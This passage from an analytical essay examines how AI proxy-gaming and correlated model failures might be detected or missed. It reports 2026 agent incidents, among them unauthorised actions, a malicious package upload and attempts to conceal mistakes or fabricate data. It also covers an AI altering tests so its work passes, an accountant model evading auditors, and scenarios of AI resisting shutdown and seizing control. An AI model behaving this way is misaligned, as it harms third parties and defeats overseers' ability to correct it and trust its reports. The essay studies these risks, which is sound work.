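In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a series of incidents in which their agents did things nobody had authorised. Most involved overreach rather than gaming a proxy, but the incidents give some idea of how long a developer can take to notice what its own systems have done.

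On July 18, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7, so they had the tip for 81 days without knowing where it came from. OpenAI took months to discover or disclose two incidents that it rated "critical", according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

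An earlier group of incidents came from a mistake in Anthropic's security tests. The company had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic announced the problem on July 30 after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

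Anthropic says that the models never strayed from the exercises they had been given and never tried to hide what they had done. That makes the incidents poor evidence about gaming, but it makes the delays more striking. The developer also had complete logs, and some of the models' actions left traces on other people's computers, whereas a gamed measure may leave nothing that an outsider would notice.

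Some of OpenAI's cases come closer to gaming a measure. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that the six OpenAI published on September 16 included attempts to conceal mistakes and fabricate data. The cases occurred during training or evaluation.

The public's delay also includes the time a company takes to announce what it has discovered. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events. The public therefore depends largely on what companies choose to report.

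Still, delays of a few months are short compared with six years for Volkswagen's software or 19 for Sapa's certificates. But the shorter delays come only from incidents that somebody found, and agents of this kind have not existed long enough for a delay to reach ten years.

### The argument for a shorter delay

AI systems can do the same task far more often than people, so rare failures appear sooner. Suppose an insurer uses a shortcut that produces an absurd price once in every 10,000 quotes. A small office that writes 1,000 quotes a year would take an average of ten years to produce its first one, while an AI system that writes 1,000 a day would take an average of ten days.

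But this works only if the failure depends on the number of trials. If the shortcut ignores the risk of flooding, a flood will expose it, and writing more quotes won't make the flood come sooner. More trials also won't change how soon cables corrode or house prices fall.

Automated checking also takes little human time. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A person who needed one minute per transcript and worked 2,000 hours a year would take about 4,000 years. No regulator could have read every inspection report or loan file in 2005. But Anthropic had to know what to look for, and by the time it did, the models had already acted.

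Training itself usually does little to favor gaming that shows late. Each attempt in the experiments by Huang and colleagues lasted at most an hour. If the reward arrives after an hour and nothing later affects it, a trick that would fail the next day earns as much as one that would last ten years. In the earlier illustration, a one-hour check removes almost none of the 100 methods, so the slow kinds still make up half of them.

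The pressure towards gaming that shows up late therefore comes mainly from a slower process, in which developers discover gaming in one model and train the next one to avoid it. This pressure would grow if developers began to train on results that arrive months later, as they do in Christiano's story.

Much of today's gaming is crude. For example, a model that scans the disk for the answer leaves a record of every command. Wang and colleagues describe a range from padding answers with extra words, through fabricating reasoning and manipulating an AI judge, to rewriting the tests. Padding is easy to notice, and comparing files can reveal that an agent has changed a test, but a fabricated argument that reaches the right answer is much harder to catch.

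Companies that already run AI systems may also notice a gamed measure fairly soon if the real outcome follows quickly. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a system that was supposed to choose useful content to show users. Clicks went up, but the system increasingly showed sensational and repetitive content, and fewer users came back. All the usual measures looked healthy, and the company noticed the problem after several weeks, when it looked at retention. This is a single engineer's account.

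### Which tasks favour each side

The two arguments apply to different tasks. AI should shorten the delay where the outcome arrives quickly or where someone can test it independently. It is more likely to lengthen the delay where the outcome depends on a rare event and the evaluation ends long before that event occurs.

| Task | When the outcome shows | Can anyone check sooner? | Likely effect of AI on the delay |
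| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repairing a small software fault | Within days | Yes, with hidden tests | Shorter |
| Choosing content for users | Within weeks or months | Yes, by tracking who comes back | Shorter |
| Building a large program | Over months or years | Partly | Shorter for broken features, perhaps longer for poor design |
| Doing open-ended research | When someone repeats the work | Yes, if the checker has independent data | Shorter if people repeat the work, longer if they don't |
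| Rating loans or certifying dams | In a housing slump or after heavy rain | Only by examining the loans or the dam | Longer if people judge by past results |

The evidence is better for the upper rows. Researchers, usually by reading logs or running extra tests, have repeatedly caught models gaming short tasks. The bottom row is so far supported only by the selection argument and the human cases, because nobody has watched AI systems do such work through a full housing cycle.

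AI could shorten the delay if people used it to examine the underlying material, for example by reading every loan file behind a mortgage security. But this helps only if the system has access to the records and someone is willing to act on what it finds. An AI reviewer could have flagged within seconds that the Brumadinho dam's safety factor of 1.09 was too low, but Vale and TÜV SÜD already had that number and the engineers to interpret it.

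## Whether failures of AI-run systems would be larger

After the Brumadinho collapse, TÜV SÜD stopped vouching for nine dams that were still standing. An AI system that certified dams could apply the same optimistic assumptions to thousands of them in an afternoon. Its failures might also be more severe because it optimizes a proxy more strongly than people do, because similar systems fail together, or because a failure spreads faster through a society with fewer backups. Researchers have measured how often different AI models make the same mistakes, but the claims about stronger optimization and faster spread rest mainly on mathematical models and scenarios.

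### When improving a proxy starts to do harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a designer who cares about several things but can tell a machine about only some of them. Because resources are limited, beyond some point the machine can improve the things on its list only by taking from the others. In their example, the designers of a content recommendation service care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise revenue and engagement quality. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it started.

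A smaller version uses the budget from Neth's bridge example, 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. Let *x* be the service's revenue, *y* its users' well-being and *x* + *y* the true value. The system raises *x* as far as it can. Well-being can fall below zero here, although neither quantity could in the bridge example.

| Stage | Revenue (*x*) | Well-being (*y*) | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
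| Best balance | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| Back to the starting value | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Well-being at zero | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Further optimisation | 4.32 | −5 | −0.68 |
| Further still | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |

In the last three rows, revenue grows by only 0.07 while true value falls by almost 10. Someone who watched only revenue would see continuous but slowing improvement throughout.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens with any incomplete proxy under two conditions. The world must become either impossible or bad if pushed far enough in any direction, and something the proxy omits must be able to fall very low. The result holds however the system optimises, but it assumes that the proxy never changes and that the system eventually gets as close to the maximum as it can, though a real system may stop long before that.

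One remedy is to stop the system from affecting anything the proxy omits, which is difficult when nobody has a full list of the omissions. Another is for people to keep updating the proxy. In the table, they would switch the system away from revenue at 3.32. Updating works only if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. When only a collapse would expose the gaming, people don't know beforehand that the proxy needs an update.

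Some evidence on updating comes from the training of language models. Wang and colleagues cite research in which developers repeatedly retrained a reward model, the program that predicts human ratings, on new feedback. The gap between proxy and true reward then grew more slowly, but each round of retraining helped less than the last.

### Damage that takes skill

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that the worst outcomes require competence. They imagine an AI system that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages rare and passing regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The AI therefore loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Its scores are excellent, but the risk of a catastrophic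 blackout grows. A less skilled system could not do this, because engineers would reject its changes.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that designers must give a highly capable system at least *D*/*p* bits of information about what they want. Here *p* is the chance that the system could bring about any particular outcome if it tried, and *D* grows with the gap between an acceptable result and the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal. A small *p* raises the minimum because the designers have to describe many acceptable alternatives.

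Suppose an acceptable result scores 0.5, an arbitrary goal leads to a score of 0.01, and *p* is one in a million. Then *D* is about 2.3 and the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is much less data than developers already collect. Marklund and colleagues arrive at an impossible amount of data because they think describing one outcome could take terabytes and designers might need millions or billions of such descriptions. The practical conclusion therefore depends heavily on numbers nobody has measured.

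The main version of the proof also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version lets groups of similar outcomes share a value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the minimum stays very large. They also show that a system with limited capabilities and an imperfect reward can do better than a system that does nothing useful. They call this "Goldilocks' Law".

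### Rare errors in the score

Strong optimisation can also fail because of a few very large errors in the proxy. Suppose a developer has a model write many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. True quality averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10. The score normally equals true quality, but one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that adds anything up to 10,000 points.

| Answers to choose from | Chance that at least one contains the trick | Average true quality of the winner |
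| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 65 |
| 100 | 10% | 73 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 62 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 50 |

With 10,000 answers, the winner is nearly always the answer with the biggest trick, and on average it is no better than one picked at random. Without the trick, the winner's quality would average 89.

Statisticians call an error *heavy-tailed* when extreme values are rare but still common enough to dominate the highest scores. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than before training. This can happen even if developers take the standard precaution of penalising the model for departing from its original behaviour. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, and quality has no upper limit, stronger optimisation keeps improving quality.

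*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless but not catastrophic, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the tail of the error distribution determines which form applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the error is unrelated to the goal and still finds a heavy-tailed case in which over-optimisation occurs.

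Kwa and colleagues also looked at two small open reward models, whose scores appeared light-tailed. That is mildly reassuring about the errors, which they could not observe directly. They warn that future rewards may have heavier tails and that in practice errors are probably related to quality. The models they tested are far smaller than the best ones of 2026.

### Whether anyone can find the turning point

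*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes that developers cannot know in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm. They would need to know how the gap between the proxy and the goal behaves at the extremes, which requires a mathematical description of the goal. Developers use a proxy because they don't have that description. The paper recommends a limit on optimisation that leaves a safety margin.

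The argument assumes that people can't write down what they want from a general-purpose system, which seems right. It also treats harmful over-optimisation as a plausible default, because the proxy can diverge from what people want in any of the many respects it doesn't measure. That is less certain, and the results from the two small reward models don't support it. The recommendation is also hard to apply, because a developer who can't locate the turning point can't be sure that a given margin stops short of it.

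Developers may not need to predict the turning point if they can recognise it when they reach it. *EvalStop* (2026) compares ways of spotting training runs in which the reward keeps rising while the model gets worse. When a detector used a separate evaluation, 98.3% of the runs it flagged were bad, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of the healthy runs. A detector that used only the training loss caught 38.3% of the bad runs and wrongly flagged 24.7% of the healthy ones.

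Early detection of this kind requires an evaluation that tracks the real outcome during training, which developers can't get for dams or 30-year mortgages.

### Different models with the same mistakes

A single system that pushes a measure too far does limited damage if the systems around it are sound. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different today's models are, using the answers that hundreds of models had given to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same answer.

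| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues found no public record of a connection between them.

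Random guessing is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Even two students from different schools would agree on wrong answers more often than chance predicts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike and covers only a limited part of what the models can do.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy and accounts for each model's confidence. They compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and the more capable models made more similar mistakes.

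These models are old, but newer tests have found similar patterns. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

### What a second model adds

If models share mistakes, a second model is less useful as a check on the first. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each and gets 100 wrong. A second model with the same accuracy checks the answers and objects whenever it disagrees. If its mistakes are independent of the first model's, it will be wrong on about 10 of those 100 questions and pick the same wrong answer on about 3, so about 3 errors will go undetected. If it is instead wrong on 50 of the 100 and picks the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the rate on Helm, 30 errors will go undetected, about ten times as many.

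Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their errors as correct whenever it makes the same ones. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark other models' written answers without seeing the correct answers. One judge from the Qwen family gave a smaller Qwen model 71% and a Llama model 67%, although the smaller Qwen model had scored lower on a multiple-choice test (41% against 51%). Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher marks even after allowing for accuracy. Goel and colleagues caution that this correlation doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher marks.

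If *n* forecasters are equally good and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, a common formula estimates that together they are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model, so by this formula ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between different models, which makes three such models worth about 1.2.

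A company could make failures less correlated by choosing models that differ more, but the benefit may be limited. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an earlier study in which combining models reduced the correlation but improved reliability less than half as much as independent models would have. The result depended heavily on which models the researchers combined. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting suppliers may overstate the real variety, so a company would need to measure how often its chosen models fail together.

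Variety can also reduce accuracy if it means using weaker models. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the correct answer, so the vote sometimes failed to select a correct answer that was available.

Even unrelated models can fail together if they all work to the same faulty standard. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that a group of any size still judges the work against a specification it did not write. The bridge inspection form does not cover the inside of the cables, so ten unrelated models filling it in will all leave that out.

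### Shared weaknesses and shared timing

These studies measure whether models share weaknesses, but a common-cause failure also requires those weaknesses to show at the same time, as in the example of the 100 dams. If one AI model certifies many bridges with a bad method, the first collapse may expose the method in time to save the rest. But a single fall in house prices can reveal all the mistakes of a model that rates mortgages.

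Some decisions do reach many people at the same time. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. In a fuller simulation, applicants who received offers tended to get jobs they liked better when employers' rankings were similar.

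A shared model can also make repairs much faster. Builders have spent years replacing cladding on English towers one building at a time, but a developer that runs a model on its own computers can replace that model for every customer within a day. A thousand human inspectors who shared a bad habit would have to be retrained one by one. This is a strong reason not to assume that widespread use of one model must make failures larger.

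The quick repair has limits, though. It doesn't reach copies that people downloaded and run themselves. It also corrects only future work, so someone still has to recheck the dams that the old model certified. A hurried replacement could give every customer a new fault at once. Nobody will order the repair until people have worked out that the model is to blame, and finding the cause can take years, as it did for NASA with Sapa's aluminium.

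### AI and the speed of financial crises

Finance is where economists have thought most about failures that spread quickly. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that AI makes existing weaknesses worse, chiefly heavy borrowing, shortages of cash and the difficulty of seeing who owes what to whom. AI systems process information better and faster than people do, many of them use the same data, and they operate in markets where each investor's best choice depends on what the others do.

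Suppose ten funds hold the same bond, worth $100 to each if there is no sell-off. A fund that sells early gets $95, and a fund that still holds the bond after a sell-off has only $70. If a fund puts the chance of a sell-off at *p*, holding is worth 100 − 30*p* on average, so selling is better once *p* exceeds one in six. AI systems with the same data could all reach that point in the same minute, whereas human managers might reach it on different days, which would give the central bank time to lend to the market.

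The same systems could also calm a market, since none will sell if each correctly predicts that the others will hold. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that AI can steady markets in ordinary times, but they expect crises to unfold in minutes or hours rather than days or weeks, and to cause larger losses. Their conclusions come from a model of how investors behave, and no one has yet observed a crisis of this kind.

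A faster crisis leaves less time to protect what has not yet failed. The rating agencies wasted the months they had before the mass downgrades of 2007, but they would have had no such time in a crisis that lasted an afternoon.

Central bankers have started to look for evidence. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) says that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole financial system. The committee expected the risks to grow, perhaps quickly, and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was running simulations that would cover herding, in which many traders do the same thing at once.

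By July 2026 the Bank was describing AI as a growing threat to financial stability, but mostly for other reasons. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*, mention investors' heavy bets on AI's success and banks' greater exposure to cyberattacks. According to UK Finance (2026), a banking industry group, the Bank warned in its July report that banks may have less time to fix security flaws. A fall in AI companies' share prices could do great damage without any AI system failing, so the July warning only partly supports Danielsson and Uthemann's argument.

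Investors can also herd without AI. The Bank's March record describes a few hedge funds with similar strategies in several countries' government bond markets. After war broke out in the Middle East, hedge funds cut their net borrowing against British government bonds by £19 billion, or 21%, and the market kept functioning. To show that AI makes such episodes worse, researchers would need to compare AI-run trading with what people already do.

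### Backups and switches

A company whose AI system fails might switch it off and go back to people or older software. In his conference slides *AI and financial stability*, Danielsson (2025) objects that this may not be possible. A stock exchange can suspend trading for an hour, but if banks depend on AI to function, turning it off might cause more disruption than leaving it on.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, is more optimistic about failures in which no AI system is working against the people trying to stop it. He proposes automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt stock markets or shut down nuclear reactors, to cut the links through which one system's failure sets off another's. He argues that governments and companies could install them now with fairly little political difficulty. He also recommends preparing food, medicine and power supplies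 for a shutdown, partly because officials will be more willing to order one if they expect the disruption to be manageable.

People remain a useful backup if they stay independent of the models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a community of human forecasters had an error score of 0.084, against 0.161 for the best language model tested. Newer models may have narrowed that gap. The paper also warns that forecasters may lose their independence as they rely more on AI tools.

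### Harm that builds up before a shock

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), contrasts a sudden catastrophe caused by an extremely powerful AI system with one that builds up over time. In the second kind, AI contributes to many smaller harms, such as manipulation, security breaches, surveillance, economic disruption and loss of rights. Each seems manageable, but they aggravate one another and make society less able to recover. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse.

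Suppose a shock paralyses a city only if three independent backups all fail, and each has a 10% chance of failing. The shock then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paralysing the city. If the city has closed two of the backups because it never needed them, the chance rises to 1 in 10. Nobody would notice any difference in the years before the shock. If the shock were many AI systems failing at once, it would be what Paul Christiano has called a "correlated automation failure".

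Kasirzadeh's account is a scenario supported by reasoning about how complex systems fail. It is hard to test as a whole, since a society close to collapse may look much like one that isn't. Some of the individual harms can be measured, but measuring them doesn't show they will combine as the account describes. People also repair things, and a series of smaller failures may lead them to add backups.

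Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on such repairs in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that its effects will arrive at the slower pace at which people and organisations change. They regard society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks and call for institutional reform. If they are right about the pace, many organisations will still have older systems and experienced staff when the first serious failures occur.

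They and Kasirzadeh both value resilience and differ mainly on how much of it will be left. Slow adoption protects people only while it lasts, and a company that has replaced its loan officers with AI can't quickly bring them back. The Bank of England's committee also thought the risks in finance could grow fast. Neither side has direct measurements of how well organisations would manage without their AI systems. A bank could measure this by switching its AI systems off for a day and counting how many payments it still makes on time.

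## Whether there would be a visible collapse at all

If a bank could no longer make payments without its AI systems, it would find out soon after they failed, because its customers would complain. But some of what people want from companies and governments can disappear while everything keeps running. If AI systems pursue proxies for those things, there might be no collapse to expose the problem, or the collapse might come only when nobody can repair the damage.

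### Going out with a whimper

Paul Christiano argued for both possibilities in *What failure looks like* (2019), two years before his story about factories and sensors. Part I starts by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from those that are hard to measure. A campaign can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because it soon finds out which messages work, but it can't learn that way how to help Bob decide whether Alice would make the country better. Christiano also contrasts reducing reported crime with preventing crime, and increasing people's wealth on paper with increasing their real control over resources.

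People already tend to pursue measurable goals, and Christiano expects machine learning to make this worse by trying enormous numbers of strategies. In this scenario, as in his later story, people correct the proxies at first but eventually have to leave this to AI systems too. Companies end up profiting by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and the police reduce complaints by suppressing them.

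Christiano writes that there may not be "any discrete point" at which people agree that things have gone wrong. In his scenario, many people feel uneasy and some demand reform, but they don't know what to reform. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. Experts disagree about whether the situation is bad, because people really do get richer for a while.

The underlying outcome in Part I is people's ability to steer their society, which can't visibly collapse the way a dam can. Diesel exhaust also caused harm without a collapse, but researchers could measure it on the road. There is no agreed way to measure how much control people have over their future.

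In the comments under the post, Christiano clarified that he did expect a visible end, because he thought AI systems would take over by force fairly soon afterwards, perhaps within about a year. He is therefore claiming that no obvious failure happens while people could still change course, which is easier to defend than claiming that none ever happens.

### Going out with a bang

Part II is about AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system has a reason to score well in training, because developers deploy systems that score well. Its score therefore looks the same as that of a system that simply does its job. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem well behaved then rewards the appearance of good behavior.

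Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. He saw some reason for hope, because training changes a system gradually and might teach it to do the right thing before it is clever enough to benefit from seeking influence.

In his scenario, these systems first gain influence by being useful. Occasionally one fails openly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. Eventually society becomes so dependent on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. The systems then have less reason to behave well. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack sets off the first failures, and these create unfamiliar conditions in which other systems fail too.

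Everyone would see the collapse in Christiano's scenario, but very little would be recoverable. Survivors can rebuild after an ordinary disaster, but here the systems that caused it would still be there, and people probably couldn't get rid of them.

The researcher Richard Ngo objected in the comments that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that mass defections can happen without much coordination, as when many Chinese military commanders became warlords in the early twentieth century. Ngo later lowered his confidence in the scenario because it was vague about what the failing systems do and what would make the damage irreversible. His criticism is fair, because it is hard to look for early signs of a failure that nobody has described in detail.

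### How fixing small failures could remove the warnings

Christiano expected people to understand the general danger. But he thought they would find its size hard to judge and precautions expensive, so they might wait for a clear warning before acting. He added that if people do well at stopping small failures early, they "may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all".

For example, a company's AI accountant hides a $1,000 loss. An auditor notices, and the company retrains the system. If the system has become honest, no larger loss follows. If it has only learned which accounts the auditor checks, the company may also see no losses for years, until one is large enough to ruin it.

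A quiet record is only weak evidence that the accountant is honest. Suppose the company initially thinks the accountant is equally likely to be honest or to have learned to avoid the auditor. It expects a 95% chance of ten quiet years if the accountant is honest and an 80% chance if it has learned to avoid the auditor. After ten quiet years, the chance that the accountant is honest rises from 50% to only 54% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80)).

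This doesn't mean people should let small failures grow. When one of 100 dams burst in the earlier example, engineers could save the rest because they found the defect and repaired it in the other dams. Christiano's remark matters most when developers remove the visible failure but leave its cause in place.

### A state that lives on taxes from automated firms

The position paper *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without any AI system seeking power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. As AI replaces human work and thought, that need weakens, and people's formal means of control may weaken with it.

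One of their examples is a state that gets most of its money from taxes on AI profits. The figures below are invented to show how the state's incentives change.

| | Before automation | After automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly tax revenue | $100 billion | $300 billion |
| Share that comes from people's work | 70% | 5% |
| Revenue lost if a tenth of workers stop working | $7 billion | $1.5 billion |
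| Loss as a share of all revenue | 7% | 0.5% |

Before automation, a government that drove a tenth of its workers to strike or emigrate would lose 7% of its revenue. Afterwards it would lose very little, and it could let schools decline and still pay all its bills. Nothing has to break down, and for a while people might receive more generous benefits than ever. They would discover how little influence they had only when their interests conflicted with those of the automated firms, for instance over the electricity supply of a town next to a data centre.

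Governments also listen to people for reasons other than money. Norway has remained a democracy through decades of large oil revenues, although it was already one before it found oil and it also taxes its workers. The argument therefore holds only if elections also lose influence over governments. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which would make them richer still.

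An independent statistician could also find evidence of neglect without waiting for a collapse, by showing that people in the automated state had become poorer or were dying younger. It might be harder to get the government to act on the figures when it no longer needs the people they describe.

### Why people might not change course

Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, asked why people would not simply reverse the changes in Part I. He gives five reasons, which also apply to the automated state:

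- **Short-term incentives.** If the state taxes automated firms more heavily to protect its people, the firms may move to a neighbouring country. Each country may therefore hold back even if all of them would be better off acting together.
- **Regulatory capture.** The firms' owners benefit from the system and can lobby against reform.
- **Genuine ambiguity.** Incomes and health statistics look good, while critics can point only to a vague sense that life should be better.
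- **Dependency.** If AI systems do most medical and legal work, the state may have closed its medical and law schools. Clarke compares switching the systems off to giving up electricity.
- **Opposition.** Taking back control would lower the AI systems' scores, so they have a reason to resist.

How an AI system resists depends on how general it is. Clarke imagines a police system that tries to minimise the number of complaints by the end of each day. It might offer better protection to people who don't complain, but it would not plan a long propaganda campaign. A more general system could try to divide its opponents or cut funding for research into alternatives.

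The first three reasons mainly explain delay. Clarke uses dependency and opposition to explain why the loss could become permanent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on the piece, also found those two the most important.

Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand, where the Māori were the only inhabitants in 1769. Trade with the British brought them guns and metal tools. Tribes without guns suffered badly in wars with tribes that had them, so each tribe had good reason to trade. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi. By 1872 the British had gained substantial control through cheap land purchases, broken agreements, confiscation and war.

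New Zealand shows that a people can lose control through steps that looked sensible to those who took them. But it is a poor example of a loss without visible failure, because the Māori fought over their loss of control. Clarke himself calls such precedents far from decisive and suggests looking for cases where the same pressures did not lead to a permanent loss.

### Changes that are too fast or too slow

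Clarke also points out that warnings can be useless when a change is too fast or too slow. The first warning of a very fast change may be the disaster itself, while people may never see a warning of a very slow one, or may ignore the warnings they get.

If a country's average income fell by 30% in a month, people would know something was wrong but might not have time to save much. At 1% a year, the same fall would take about 36 years. There would be plenty of time to act, but no single year would stand out, and young adults would not remember how people used to live. Clarke thinks climate change might have prompted more cooperation if its effects had come faster. But on balance he leans towards thinking fast progress is worse, because institutions move slowly even after an alarm.

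Christiano expects the later stages to be fast. He wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that the step from AI with a large impact on the world to an unrecognisable world would probably take years rather than decades, and might take months. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* says he now gives only a 40% chance to a "slow" takeoff, in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Even a slow takeoff would leave governments little time to study a first failure.

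### Shulman's reply

Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, replied to Christiano that the middle state is unstable. If people have fairly well-aligned AI, meaning systems that mostly try to do what people want, they will immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse much of the damage, such as websites manipulating users to get clicks. If they have already lost the power to do this, they will eventually lose nearly all control. Shulman therefore expected one extreme or the other, though he could also imagine AI taking over some countries while others kept control of their systems.

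In the automated state, citizens could ask an AI adviser which laws would restore their influence. If the adviser is good and the government adopts its proposals, the decline ends without a collapse. Shah was similarly hopeful that AI would improve human reasoning, so that people would solve the problems in Part I by default. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

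Another commenter, SoerenMind, objected that partly aligned systems might also aim at the wrong thing when people ask them to solve alignment. Using them this way works best if people can check the answers. Citizens can check what a proposed law says much more easily than whether it will give them more influence in twenty years.

Shulman's argument also depends on people wanting the same repairs. An AI system that faithfully serves the owner of an automated firm may help the owner lobby against those repairs. Better alignment would remove opposition from the AI systems themselves, but not the conflicts of interest behind Clarke's first two reasons.

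### Open conflict and visible failures

Gradual scenarios may also underestimate how much people would resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms, for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People who expect to lose out also form movements and demand new policies.

People may react to a decline before it has done much harm. A false rumour that a bank is failing can make its customers withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Jedlička argues that the expectation of powerful AI could similarly set off a social upheaval before the technology arrives. People would then see the decline and contest it, and they might reverse it.

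This usefully corrects any account in which the public stays passive. But Christiano's Part I already includes popular movements for reform, and he worries that they will aim at the wrong things. In the automated state, protesters might win larger benefits and still have no more influence over the government. Jedlička's historical comparisons show that people often resist new technology, but they don't show that the resistance would be aimed at the right things.

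In a later online discussion, Christiano himself expected many visible failures, including AI employees embezzling money, AI assistants threatening their users and AI soldiers deserting. He thought these would convince most people that there was a serious problem. He saw perhaps a 10–20% chance that all AI systems would want to take over, in which case the only frightening event would be a failed attempt.

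He thought it much more likely that people would gradually eliminate the other failures until only the patient, treacherous kind remained. The earlier failures would serve as a warning only if people were willing to generalise from them. This fits his 2019 remark, because people could see many failures at first and none in the period that matters most.

The agent incidents of 2026 match the start of this picture, since some involved attempts to conceal mistakes or fabricate data. But they don't settle what people should infer from them. A comment on *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* points out that a "warning shot" is a conclusion rather than an observation, as one person may see a warning where another sees a minor bug that developers can easily fix.

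### What people can learn before the first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much more pessimistic about learning from failures. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that people will have to make dangerously powerful AI safe on the "first critical try", the first time that a failure would be fatal. He draws a comparison with neural networks, in which researchers used a complicated and fragile function called a sigmoid for decades before they widely adopted a much simpler one, max(*x*, 0), that worked far better. Yudkowsky expects people to face the critical try with similarly complicated and fragile methods, because they will not have had time to discover the simple ones that work.

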